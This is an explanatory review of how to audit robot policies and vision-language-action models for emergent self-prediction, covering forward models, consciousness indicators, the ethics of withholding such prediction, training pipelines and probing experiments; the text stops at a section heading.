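# Auditing robot policies and vision-language-action models for emergent self-prediction

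## What self-prediction is and why some would keep it out of robots

In a robot, self-prediction means predicting how the robot's own actions will affect its body, sensors and surroundings. Engineers sometimes build it in on purpose, but it may also arise in a network trained only to act. That possibility matters to people who worry about creating sentient machines (machines that can feel), because some of them would keep self-prediction out of robots as a precaution.

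A robot arm reaching for a mug might get images from a camera on its wrist and joint angles from sensors, while a computer sends new commands to its motors several times a second. The function that maps these observations to the next command is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network. A policy doesn't have to predict anything. In principle, it could react to each image with a motor command, much as a thermostat reacts to the temperature.

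Engineers commonly train such a policy in one of two ways. In imitation learning, people steer the arm through many reaches, and an optimiser adjusts the network until its commands match theirs. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries its own movements, and the optimiser makes the ones that lead to reward (here, a grasped mug) more likely. Either kind of training is model-free if the robot has no component that predicts the environment and no training objective rewards such prediction. Model-based training adds a forward model f, which predicts the next state s′ from the present state s and an action a (here, a motor command), so that s′ ≈ f(s, a). The robot can then try a command on the model before sending it to the motors.

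The term "forward model" comes from the study of movement in animals and people. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, describe a forward model as one that runs in the same direction as the limb it imitates, from motor command to resulting movement. An inverse model runs the other way, from a desired movement to the command that would produce it, a = g(s, s\*), where s is the current state and s\* the desired one. Feeding that command into the forward model f gives back the desired state: f(s, g(s, s\*)) = s\*. *InFoRM*, a recent model of human movement control, also calls the inverse model a "controller", and a robot's policy resembles an inverse model much more than a forward one. The forward model receives a duplicate of the motor command, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict the sensory result of the movement. Kawato and Cortese add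 that forward models are easy to train because the feedback after each command shows what the model should have predicted. Any robot that records its commands and camera images is therefore collecting the training data a forward model needs.

### Five grades of self-prediction

Saying that a robot "predicts itself" can mean at least five different things, and an audit has to distinguish them. Most of the tests for them use the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small model that an auditor trains to read a chosen quantity, such as the height of the gripper, from those activations. In an intervention, the auditor changes the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

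| Grade | In the reaching arm | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the present state | Where the gripper and the mug are now | A probe recovers the current positions in scenes that played no part in its training |
| Closed-loop forecast | Where the gripper will be in half a second if the policy acts as usual | A probe reads the future position from activations better than an equally simple probe that gets only the present state |
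| Action-conditional prediction | Where the gripper would go under any command, including commands the policy would never send | Hold the state fixed, swap the command, and check that the predicted outcome moves to the correct new value |
| Prediction specific to the robot's own body and sensors | How this arm will move, and how that will look through this camera | Lengthen a finger or tilt the lens, let the arm move a little, and check that predictions about the arm adjust while those about other objects stay put |
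| Use | A prediction alters the next command, or the reading of a touch or an image | Overwrite the prediction and check that the command or the reading shifts as the false prediction implies |

The difference between a closed-loop forecast and an action-conditional prediction is the easiest to miss. Suppose the gripper is at position x, the mug is at m, and the policy always commands a step of half the remaining distance, so that a = (m − x)/2. The next position is x + a. A network could forecast that position as (x + m)/2 without representing the command at all, and it would be correct as long as the policy acted as usual. With the gripper at 0 and the mug at 20 centimetres, both formulas give 10. If an engineer overrides the motor with a command of −4, the arm moves to −4, which matches x + a, but (x + m)/2 still gives 10. Recordings of ordinary operation cannot distinguish the two formulas,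 because every command in them equals (m − x)/2.

Whether the network uses a self-prediction is a separate question, and it arises for every kind. A probe may decode an accurate forecast from the activations even if no later part of the network uses it.

### Prediction as an indicator of consciousness

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) offers a specific way to connect computation, such as a formula for gripper positions, with feeling. Its nineteen authors, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This is the view that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They then list fourteen "indicator properties", most of them taken from neuroscientific theories. On this account, the more of these properties a system has,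 the more likely it is to be conscious.

Two of the fourteen indicators concern agency and embodiment. The agency indicator requires a system to learn from feedback and choose outputs in pursuit of goals, and it counts for more if the system responds flexibly to competing goals. The embodiment indicator requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including at least some systematic effects, and to use that model in perception or control. Such a model is also called a forward model, as the paper notes.

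They reason that when the mug shifts in the wrist camera's image, either the mug or the arm has moved. To tell which, a system must track its own movements and predict their sensory effects, and in doing so it implicitly separates a self, located in a moving body, from an environment. The philosopher Susan Hurley and others have argued that consciousness needs a single point of view of this sort. Sensorimotor theories of perception, which treat seeing as using practical knowledge of how movement changes the view, suggest a similar conclusion.

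A forward model used only for planning does not meet Butlin and colleagues' indicator for embodiment. They treat AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as an agent without a body, even though it evaluated the expected consequences of possible moves, which is action-conditional prediction. They identify two uses of forward models as characteristic of embodiment: distinguishing self-caused from outside changes in perception, and correcting a limb's position while it moves. Because they word the indicator in terms of what a system computes, a program that steers a virtual body can also meet it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the indicator in the same way and emphasizes telling self-caused from world-caused change.

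Butlin and colleagues then applied the two indicators to three systems of the time, including PaLM-E, a language model that took in text and images and wrote plans, which a separate policy unit turned into robot movements. Both parts had learned by imitating people. Butlin and colleagues found it hard to see how the whole system could have acquired a model of its own effects, since it had not been trained as a whole and had never received the results of its outputs during training. They thought the policy unit was more likely to have such a model, because its input included recent observations and it might therefore detect that a block was sliding north when the instruction was to move it east. But they objected that it learned which observations tend to follow one another, and which outputs people produce, without learning how its own outputs change what it observes. They did not reach a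 firm conclusion. The same objection would apply to any vision-language-action model (a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs actions) that learned only from demonstrations.

The second system was a virtual rodent with 38 degrees of freedom, trained by reinforcement learning. Its recurrent network could carry past inputs and outputs forward, which the paper considered plausibly sufficient for learning a self-model. But its surroundings never changed on their own, and it might have solved its tasks with a few stereotyped runs and jumps. AdA, a DeepMind agent in a simulated 3D world, had a simpler body but was explicitly trained to predict future actions, values and rewards from a long record that included its own past actions. The paper judged AdA perhaps the most likely of the three to count as embodied, but considered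 none of them a strong candidate for consciousness.

All of these verdicts rest on the network's design, its training data and the demands of the task. Nobody examined the rodent's network for the self-model that its architecture permitted. Butlin and colleagues note that it is often unclear what deep networks represent in their intermediate layers, and a robot policy's embodiment indicator would have to be found in those layers.

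Butlin, Long and others revised the proposal in 2025. As *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes the revision, it handles indicators in a Bayesian way: finding one shifts the credence that a system is conscious and never settles it. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on the method, writes out the arithmetic. With C for "the system is conscious" and I for "it shows the indicator",

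P(C | I) / P(not C | I) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | not C)].

Someone might start at odds of 1 to 99 that a machine is conscious, and think a conscious machine is three times as likely as an unconscious one to show the indicator. Finding the indicator would then multiply those odds by three, raising their credence from 1 per cent to about 3. The commentary objects that nobody can calibrate this multiplier for machines. Calibration would require a set of artificial systems already known to be conscious or not, and no such set exists. The argument for withholding self-prediction therefore rests on a multiplier that most people in the debate think is above one but that nobody can measure.

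### Reafference and the self-model

Biologists studied the moving observer's problem long before roboticists did. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) describes a classic experiment in which Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down and held it in place with wax. The fly circled uncontrollably in the light but moved almost normally in darkness. They inferred that the fly's nervous system compares its own movement commands with the motion of the image on the eye. Inverting the head reversed that image motion, so the correction had the wrong sign and each turn triggered more turning.

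*Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) places this kind of feedback near the beginning of animal life. Reafference is any effect of an organism's own actions on its senses, as opposed to exafference, which comes from outside. Because reafference is correlated with the actions that cause it, an animal can predict and use it. For example, when a jellyfish tilts as it swims, small weights shift in the gravity sensors around its rim, and the resulting signal helps it right itself. The paper proposes that such loops, together with the shape of the body, give an animal a "body-self", an organisation that lets it sense and act as one unit.

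The early stages need little prediction, which matters to anyone drafting rules about robots. Jékely and colleagues describe how sponges, which have no nervous system, use cilia to track the water flow they themselves produce. In their account, the dedicated pathway that registers an animal's own commands and their expected effects came later. They call this pathway corollary discharge, and others call it efference copy. A jellyfish can right itself without distinguishing a tilt it caused from one caused by a wave. The mug-reaching arm has reafference from its first movement because its camera is mounted on its wrist, and it would have reafference even without a forward model. Jékely and colleagues also take the body-self to be more basic than a conscious self, so they are arguing about the roots of selfhood and do not claim that reafference produces feeling.

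Vallortigara does make such a claim, after noting that earlier accounts leave the step from reafference to consciousness unclear. In his proposal, a touch on the finger triggers a small bodily reaction, and an efference copy of that reaction accompanies the sensory signal. If the finger was moving towards the object, the copy of the movement command cancels the copy of the reaction, and the animal perceives an object without much sensation. If the object struck a resting finger, nothing cancels the copy, and the animal feels the touch. This requires at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and one neuron between them. On this theory, the threshold for feeling is very low, and the component to worry about is a comparator that receives copies of motor commands. The theory is speculative, and he supports it mainly by appealing to how touch seems to the person touched.

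The ethical argument comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at machine consciousness or knowingly risks it. He gives four conditions that he considers necessary for suffering:

- the system is conscious;
- it has a phenomenal self-model, a conscious representation of itself to which it attributes its states;
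- some of those states have negative value for it;
- the self-model is "transparent", meaning that the system cannot recognise it as a model and so takes its contents as simply real.

On his account, blocking any one of these conditions prevents suffering. He focuses on the self-model, arguing that deliberately creating artificial phenomenal selves, however rudimentary, should be a red line, and that anything able to activate such a self-model should be treated as a moral object. He says that a complex organism uses its self-model to keep predicting its own behaviour. He also argues that a robot operating under a phenomenally transparent body model would identify with that model, and so with any negative state that became part of it.

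A robot arm's forward model maps commands to positions, and nothing in that mapping makes it conscious or transparent in Metzinger's sense. Extending his red line to a ban on forward models requires the further premise that a predictive body model is a likely first stage of a self-model that feels. Metzinger also considers a remedy that would keep the prediction. Engineers might build machines with opaque self-models, so that the machine has a model of the system without identifying with it. He concedes, following Agarwal and Edelman, that this could require more computing power.

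### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Much of the opposition holds that self-prediction is the wrong thing to look for, and the human cerebellum may support this view. *The Forward Model* reviews the idea that the cerebellum, whose circuitry is remarkably uniform, performs one computation throughout, with the forward model as a leading candidate. *An information integration theory of consciousness* reports that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but, judging by lesions and surgical removals, contributes very little directly to conscious experience. If both are right, people do a great deal of forward modelling that adds nothing to what they feel. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cerebellum sends its results back to the cortex, where their use may be what matters for experience, and the cortex may well run forward models of its own.

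Even theories that explain consciousness through forward models require more than a robot arm would have. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) argue that awareness depends on a hierarchy of forward models that predict the organism's own sensory processing. Predicting where the gripper will be doesn't meet this requirement, because the gripper's position is not sensory processing. *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience*, which defends a similar hierarchical theory, states that the arrangement of forward models, not their mere presence, makes experience likely. It also concludes that insects and even fish most likely lack experience, which many biologists would dispute.

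*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) replies to Metzinger that sentience does not require a self-model and implies only a capacity to sense the environment. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge philosophers who think that a being that cannot act at all could still have experiences. If so, a robot without any self-prediction might feel, and withholding the forward model would not guarantee that it doesn't. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) goes further and argues that Metzinger's case for a moratorium rests on a category error.

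Others doubt that we can tell from a system's computations whether it is conscious. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* contrasts functionalism with biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to living bodies, and questions whether anyone can judge that a particular machine is conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that we should remain agnostic even about a system that had all of the 2023 indicators. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* argues that building internal representations into a machine does not by itself establish that it feels anything, and that a machine that had them without feeling anything would not show that conscious animals don't need them.

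These objections weaken the link between self-prediction and sentience but don't eliminate it. A person who gives functionalism some credence and thinks creating a suffering machine would be very bad can still reasonably prefer a robot without the embodiment indicator, if leaving it out has few drawbacks and the robot really does lack it.

### The withholding rule

The withholding rule turns that preference into a requirement that robots not contain or use self-prediction, to reduce the risk of creating sentience. What an inspector would have to check depends on the rule's exact wording, and several wordings are possible. A rule about components is easy to follow. The engineers of the mug-reaching arm would leave out the forward model, drop any training objective that involves predicting, and train the policy on demonstrations or reward alone. But the arguments from consciousness are about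 what a system computes, not which components it was built with, so it remains to be asked whether a robot without the component also lacks the capacity for self-prediction.

Self-prediction might emerge in a robot even if its designers leave it out. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) points out that, on some views, the building blocks of consciousness can emerge as a side effect of other capacities, such as perception and robust agency. A game-playing agent has learned to plan although its designers gave it no model of the game. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained simulated robots on a rotating series of tasks and found a group of neurons that stayed comparatively stable as the tasks changed. They interpret this group as a representation of the robot's body, although the controllers had no self-modelling component,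 and they don't claim that the robots are conscious. However, a group of neurons could stay stable through every change of task without predicting anything.

Watching a robot will not show whether it predicts itself either. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* warns that when a machine speaks, remembers and acts, people can attribute a mind to it that its mechanisms do not warrant. The reverse error is just as possible with an arm that silently picks up mugs. Two arms could make the same reach even if only one computed something equivalent to f(s, a) between camera and motors, and the difference would lie in their activations.

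## How prediction can enter a policy that was not built to predict

Some part of a robot's training can reward prediction even when its engineers leave out a forward model. This is hard to rule out for a vision-language-action model (VLA), because its training has several stages and usually begins with networks that other organisations trained. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, is a good example because its developers released their robot data and code as well as the network.

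### From web data to motor commands

Training begins with a vision-language model, called the backbone, which takes images and text and outputs text. The backbone in *OpenVLA* (2024) has a vision encoder that turns image patches into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those lists into a form a language model accepts, and the language model Llama 2. Llama 2 had already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Recent VLAs follow the same plan with other backbones, most of which have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

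Learning to predict text doesn't teach a network to send motor commands, but it does reward some knowledge of consequences. A network can better continue the sentence "She let go of the glass and it" if it has learned that glasses fall. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that next-token prediction can implicitly supervise a policy, a forward model or an inverse model, depending on what the text has already given and what comes next. This knowledge is general, though, and web text is unlikely to reveal how far a particular gripper moves on a particular command.

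In the next stage, the network learns to imitate. OpenVLA's developers used about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations, in which each command consists of seven numbers that mainly specify a change in the gripper's position and orientation. They divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave every bin its own token, so that the language model could output a command as if it were text. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

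L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | o, ℓ, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where o is the current image, ℓ the instruction and aᵢ the token for the i-th number in the demonstrated command. The next image doesn't appear in this formula. A network could be entirely wrong about what a command will do and incur no loss, as long as it outputs the command the demonstrator chose.

The consequences of commands affect the loss indirectly, because demonstrators choose commands for their effects. If people steer the arm around a cup to avoid knocking it over, a network that can predict the collision may match their commands more easily. But a network that has only learned to keep away from cups would match them too. OpenVLA receives a single image with no history, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out, so it can't compare the view before a command with the view after it.

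*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probed the network for predictive information and attributed what it found to "policy-based RL". That description of this stage is inaccurate, because OpenVLA's developers used imitation, with no reward and no practice. Butlin and colleagues' objection about learning only from demonstrations therefore applies to OpenVLA.

Developers also choose the form in which the network outputs a command. Instead of tokens, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a small added network that produces the numbers directly, which is a kind of regression. Many newer models use flow matching, which Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*. In training, the engineers mix a demonstrated command a with random noise ε,

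a^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa,

and the network learns to output the direction from the noise to the command, a − ε. If the command is 10, the noise is 2 and τ is 0.5, the network receives 6 and should output 8. On the robot, it starts from pure noise and moves in small steps towards a plausible command. This may look like a simulated movement, but the steps run through possible commands, and the arm stays still until they finish. The choice between tokens, regression and flow matching gives the network no new reason to predict its environment.

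Having to output several commands at once might lead a policy to predict. Many VLAs produce a "chunk" of future commands from one observation; *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 32. The arm in the earlier example, which always moves half the remaining distance to a mug 20 centimetres away, would first move 10 centimetres, then 5. If it outputs both commands in one chunk, it has to choose the second before seeing the gripper at 10 centimetres. The network could forecast that position and halve the distance that remains, or it could learn to output a quarter of the initial distance, (m − x)/4, without forecasting anything.

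Human demonstrators are less regular than this, which creates a stronger incentive to predict. Suppose they sometimes open with a step of 8 and follow it with 6. A model that conditions its second command on its first must then learn a₂ = (m − x − a₁)/2. This formula depends on x + a₁, which is what a forward model of this arm computes. Imitation can therefore reward something close to action-conditional prediction, but only across the range of commands the demonstrators used.

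Some developers finish training with reinforcement learning. Reward depends on what a command achieves, so it gives the optimiser information about consequences that demonstrations lack, although the policy needs to learn only which commands work. This training can also take place inside a forward model. *WoVR+* (2026) trains a VLA in a learned simulator that generates video of what each command would do. The resulting policy contains no forward model, although one shaped every update to it. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes a similar simulator that would run on the VLA's own vision encoder, and suggests that success would be a sign of an implicit world model in the VLA. The proposal is untested, and even success would show only that someone can train a predictor on the encoder's output, not that the policy itself predicts.

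### Where prediction appears in current models

World-action models predict future observations openly. Lu and colleagues write the difference from a VLA as

VLA: â = f(o, ℓ)  
World-action model: (ô′, â) = f(o, ℓ),

where o now stands for the observations so far, â for the chunk of commands and ô′ for the observations expected while the robot carries it out. They describe the second kind as explicitly modelling how actions affect future states, but the equation requires less than that. A model could satisfy it by forecasting what happens when it acts as usual. In theory, an action-conditional prediction follows from the joint probabilities:

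p(o′ | o, ℓ, a) = p(o′, a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o, ℓ).

The division works only for commands that have some probability of occurring. For an arm that always moves half the remaining distance, it is undefined for a command of −4. Some world-action models generate the future first and then infer the commands that would produce it. Their prediction is a closed-loop forecast by construction, since no command exists yet when they make it, and the step that infers the commands is an inverse model.

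*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) sorts robot models by where prediction enters. The table follows that scheme and adds a navigation model from *FutureNav* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) and a manipulation model from *LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Where prediction appears | Examples | What runs on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in the robot-training loss | OpenVLA; probably π0.5 | The policy |
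| In an extra loss during training | FutureNav, Fast-WAM | The policy, with weights that the extra loss helped to set |
| Together with the commands | Cosmos Policy, DreamZero | One process that generates both |
| Before the commands | LingBot-VA, LaWAM | A predictor, and a policy that uses its output |

Even entries in the top row need careful checking. Mai and colleagues class π0.5, a VLA for household robots, as a direct VLA. But *π0.5* (2025) reports that 97.6 per cent of the examples in its first training phase came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, including other robots and the web. An auditor would have to know which loss the developers applied to each source. The later π0.7 would be easy to misclassify, because its pictures of subgoals come from a separate image-generating model, as Chen, Wang and colleagues note, and an auditor who inspected only the policy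 would miss that predictor.

FutureNav, which follows written directions through buildings, has an explicit forward model during training. One small network predicts a summary of the next view from the language model's internal states for the current view and the demonstrated action. Another predicts the same summary without the action, and a third infers the action from the change in view. Each network's loss counts a tenth as much as the loss for choosing actions. All three networks are off by default when the robot runs, but their losses have already changed the weights of the language model that chooses the actions.

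Yuan and colleagues measured what such a loss contributes. Their model Fast-WAM learns to generate video of the future during training but does not generate it when it runs. On RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 91.8 per cent of trials. Versions that did generate the future while running scored 90.6 and 91.3, whereas a version that never trained on video prediction scored 83.8. Training on video prediction therefore raised the success rate by eight points, and generating video while running did not raise it further. That second result may hold only in familiar conditions. In the experiments for *iWAM* (2026), Fast-WAM again matched a version that generates the future while running on tasks like those in training, but fell well behind it on new tasks and environments.

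*What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on the same number of examples, with each example teaching either commands or future visual features. On CALVIN, a benchmark of five-task chains, a network that used three quarters of its examples to learn future features completed 4.52 tasks in a row on average, against 4.09 for an otherwise identical network trained only on commands. On LIBERO, another benchmark, the same split did worse than its control, while an even split did better. The half of the network that learned to predict stays connected when the network runs on the robot, and it exchanges information with the half that outputs commands. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train with prediction even if they never intend to use a forecast, and a withholding rule would have to address that case.

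Computation time is becoming a weaker reason to leave the predictor off the robot. LingBot-VA needs about 4.5 seconds to generate its video and choose a chunk of commands. LaWAM predicts only a compact set of visual features for the end of the chunk, and Chen, Wang and colleagues report that LaWAM takes 187 milliseconds, slightly less than π0.5 takes without predicting anything.

### A claim about the whole training history

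OpenVLA's robot training included no loss for predicting the environment. Its developers could not rule out that the network had learned such prediction in earlier training, because the makers of Llama 2 and of OpenVLA's two vision encoders did not publish their training data. *OpenVLA* puts the likely total for this data at trillions of tokens of text and images.

The backbone can matter more than the loss used in robot training. Fast-WAM is built on Wan2.2, a video generator made to produce plausible sequences of frames. The version that scored 83.8 had no video loss during robot training, but it started from the same generator. The eight-point difference therefore measures the effect of further training in prediction, because every version in the comparison had already been trained to predict video.

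The claim that a policy was "trained without a forward model" therefore covers its whole training history. To support it, a developer would have to list the data and loss for every training stage, including the earlier training of parts that stayed frozen during robot training, and say whether the policy ever practiced in a learned simulator. If the backbone's training data is undisclosed, nobody outside the company that made it can complete the list.

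### What benchmarks can say about the backbone

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current benchmarks can't show what the backbone contributes. They distinguish understanding a scene and an instruction from choosing commands that suit the physics, such as an object's weight, friction and shape. Robotics benchmarks mostly report how often the robot completes a task, and a success can come from physical competence or from a close match to scenes in the training data. Benchmarks also count an object as new if it is missing from the robot data, although it may appear many times in the backbone's web training data. And because they contain only feasible instructions, they can't detect whether robot training has erased the backbone's ability to recognise an impossible one.

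Some experiments separate the two abilities. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), most VLAs with a vision-language backbone attempted the right action in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, even under unfamiliar conditions, but completed the task far less often. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) shows how easily wording can confound a test of physics. When the experimenters changed an object's mass and said so in the instruction, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.49. Rewording the object's name without changing its mass lowered the rate nearly as much, so most of the drop was due to the change in wording.

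Chen, Manchester and Chen propose controlled tests of this kind, which vary the physics while the meaning stays fixed, or the reverse. They also make a stronger claim, that representations learned from images and text cannot encode physical properties such as mass at any scale. This is right about an individual cup, since a photograph doesn't show whether it is full of lead. It is less convincing about general regularities, such as heavy things needing a firmer grip, which people often describe in text. Robot training also changes the backbone. OpenVLA reports that even the vision encoder had to be adjusted to get good performance. These objections don't undermine Chen, Manchester and Chen's argument against relying on success rates, which applies equally to self-prediction.

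### Hidden observations and blind agents

Two older experiments avoided the backbone problem by training small agents without web text or demonstrations. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) withheld most observations from their agents. At each step, the agent received a real observation with probability p. Otherwise it received a substitute from a small network M, which computed it from the agent's previous observation (real or substitute) and its last action. The policy received no signal indicating which kind it had. An optimiser adjusted the policy and M together to increase reward, and never compared a substitute with the observation it replaced.

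One task was to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and balance it. Agents could do this when they saw only a tenth of the frames, and about half the time when they saw a twentieth. To find out what M had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then moved them to the real task. Some of these policies could swing up the pole and balance it briefly, most often when M came from agents that had seen about 3 to 5 per cent of the frames. This is good evidence of action-conditional prediction, because the new policies chose their own actions and M's outputs had to be useful for those actions. When agents saw most frames, they didn't need M, and it never learned the dynamics.

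The predictions were only as good as the task required. One M predicted that the pole would come to rest at a tilt. On a grid where agents collected apples and avoided fires, a typical M learned how the view shifts when the agent moves down or right, but did not reliably predict the shift for other directions. Agents performed almost as well with another version of M that had more connections and fewer built-in assumptions. That version's outputs bore no recognisable relation to the next view, so an auditor looking for accurate forecasts would have missed it.

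Freeman and colleagues, however, built a module, M, that received an observation and an action and returned something in the form of an observation, so training on reward only had to turn M into a forward model. Their experiment doesn't show that an ordinary policy would develop such a module on its own. A VLA also acts without new images while it carries out a chunk of commands, which may create a similar pressure to predict. But demonstrations supply the right commands for those steps, so the VLA can learn them more easily by imitation.

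In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a point in an unfamiliar house. Each agent used a general-purpose recurrent network with no dedicated component for a map or a model. The agents had no vision or touch, only the goal's location and a sensor that tracked their own position and heading. After reinforcement learning, they reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of trials, but agents without memory almost always failed. The successful agents typically found their way by bumping into walls and following them.

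The agents' memory contained a rough map. A decoder given an agent's final memory reconstructed the floor plan near the agent's route with an average overlap of 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network that had moved along the same route. When a second agent inherited the first agent's memory, path efficiency rose from 62.9 to 85.0 per cent, and the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

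Other results come closer to self-prediction than a map does, because a map describes the surroundings without predicting the effects of an action. A probe could decode from the agent's memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. The network received its previous action as an input, much like an efference copy, so it could detect that a forward command had moved the agent less than usual. Detecting this involves comparing a command with its sensory result, as Butlin and colleagues' embodiment indicator requires. The comparison may need very little prediction, though, because the simulated movements had no noise and every unobstructed step covered exactly 25 centimetres.

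Tests of forecasting gave weaker results. A decoder could predict an agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but not over long horizons. These were closed-loop forecasts, since nobody held the state fixed and changed the action. In another test, a second agent received the first one's memory, and from then on only a record of its own actions, with no sensor readings. It often completed trips of up to about five metres, which requires keeping track of what those actions did. But Wijmans and colleagues had trained the second agent for this, so the ability may have come from that training rather than from the first agent's memory. The first agent's training also involved some prediction, because the network learned to estimate its future reward.

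The result most relevant to robots, for agents with a depth camera, was inconclusive. By the overlap measure, the trained agent's memory yielded a slightly worse map than an untrained agent's (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but the trained agent's map scored better on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked space. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when a task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see has less to remember. Familiar surroundings also offer an easier solution, which is to memorise routes. When they trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths and reached every goal there, but failed every time in a new house.

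## What good performance alone implies about a policy's knowledge

Anyone with access to a policy can test how well it performs, even when nobody can list everything that went into its training. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate forward model of its environment. The proof makes no assumptions about architecture or training, so it covers model-free policies too. Its implications for a robot depend on how wide the range of tasks has to be and what the environment includes.

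### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in the proof is a controlled Markov process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′, a probability

P(s′ | s, a),

or P for short. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A complete table of these probabilities is a forward model that gives chances instead of a single predicted state, and Richens and colleagues call it a world model. It is action-conditional, because it covers every action in every state. The proof also assumes that the number of states is finite, that there are at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

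An agent here is a policy that receives a goal as well as its observations, much as a VLA receives an instruction. It sees the true state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. The simplest goals specify a desired state or action and whether it should occur now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such sub-goals, which the agent must achieve in order, has depth n. A composite goal offers several sequences, and the agent needs to complete only one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Its choice is informative because a competent robot will attempt the repair only if that is reasonably likely to work.

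The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds).

If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that when the mug-reaching arm closes its gripper on the handle, it gets hold of the mug with probability 0.7. An auditor could recover this number without opening the network or watching a single grasp, by giving the arm a composite goal with two alternatives:

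- move left, then attempt the grasp 25 times and succeed at most k times;
- move right, then attempt the grasp 25 times and succeed more than k times.

Any two different actions could replace left and right. Both alternatives require the same grasping command every time, so the arm can't influence how many attempts succeed, and its first move is effectively a bet on whether more than k will. An optimal agent chooses the more probable alternative. When k is 17, that is "more than 17", by 51 per cent to 49. When k is 18, it is "at most 18", by 66 to 34. The auditor raises k step by step and records k\*, the value at which the agent first moves left. Here k\* is 18, so the estimate is (k\* − ½)/25 = 0.70.

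An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two alternatives are close in probability. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the less probable one only if that is at least half as probable as the other. It must therefore switch at 17, 18 or 19, which gives an estimate of 0.66, 0.70 or 0.74. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state fills in the whole table.

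Theorem 1 limits the error of the estimate P̂ for any goal depth n greater than 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses up two sub-goals, one for making the grasp and one for its result, and the opening move uses one more. Twenty-five attempts therefore make a goal of depth 51. Some values of the bound are:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
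|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Goal depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must encode a fairly accurate model. If the goals are shallow, even an agent that achieves them perfectly may encode very little.

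The last row shows a weakness with rare events, because an error of 0.02 is twice the probability being estimated. Suppose the auditor asks about the mug slipping out of the gripper instead of successful grasps. Over 25 attempts, "it never slips" is the better bet whenever the chance of a slip is below about 2.7 per cent. An optimal agent would therefore place the same bets whether the mug slipped once in 50 grasps or never. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or some failures need not learn every low-probability transition. These could include the accidents that a safety engineer most wants a robot to anticipate.

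Even in a small world with 20 states and five actions, the procedure needs 20 × 5 × 20 × 25 = 50,000 bets if each bet allows 25 attempts. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search over k would greatly reduce this number, since the auditor needs to find only the point where the choice switches.

### An experiment with agents that already had a model

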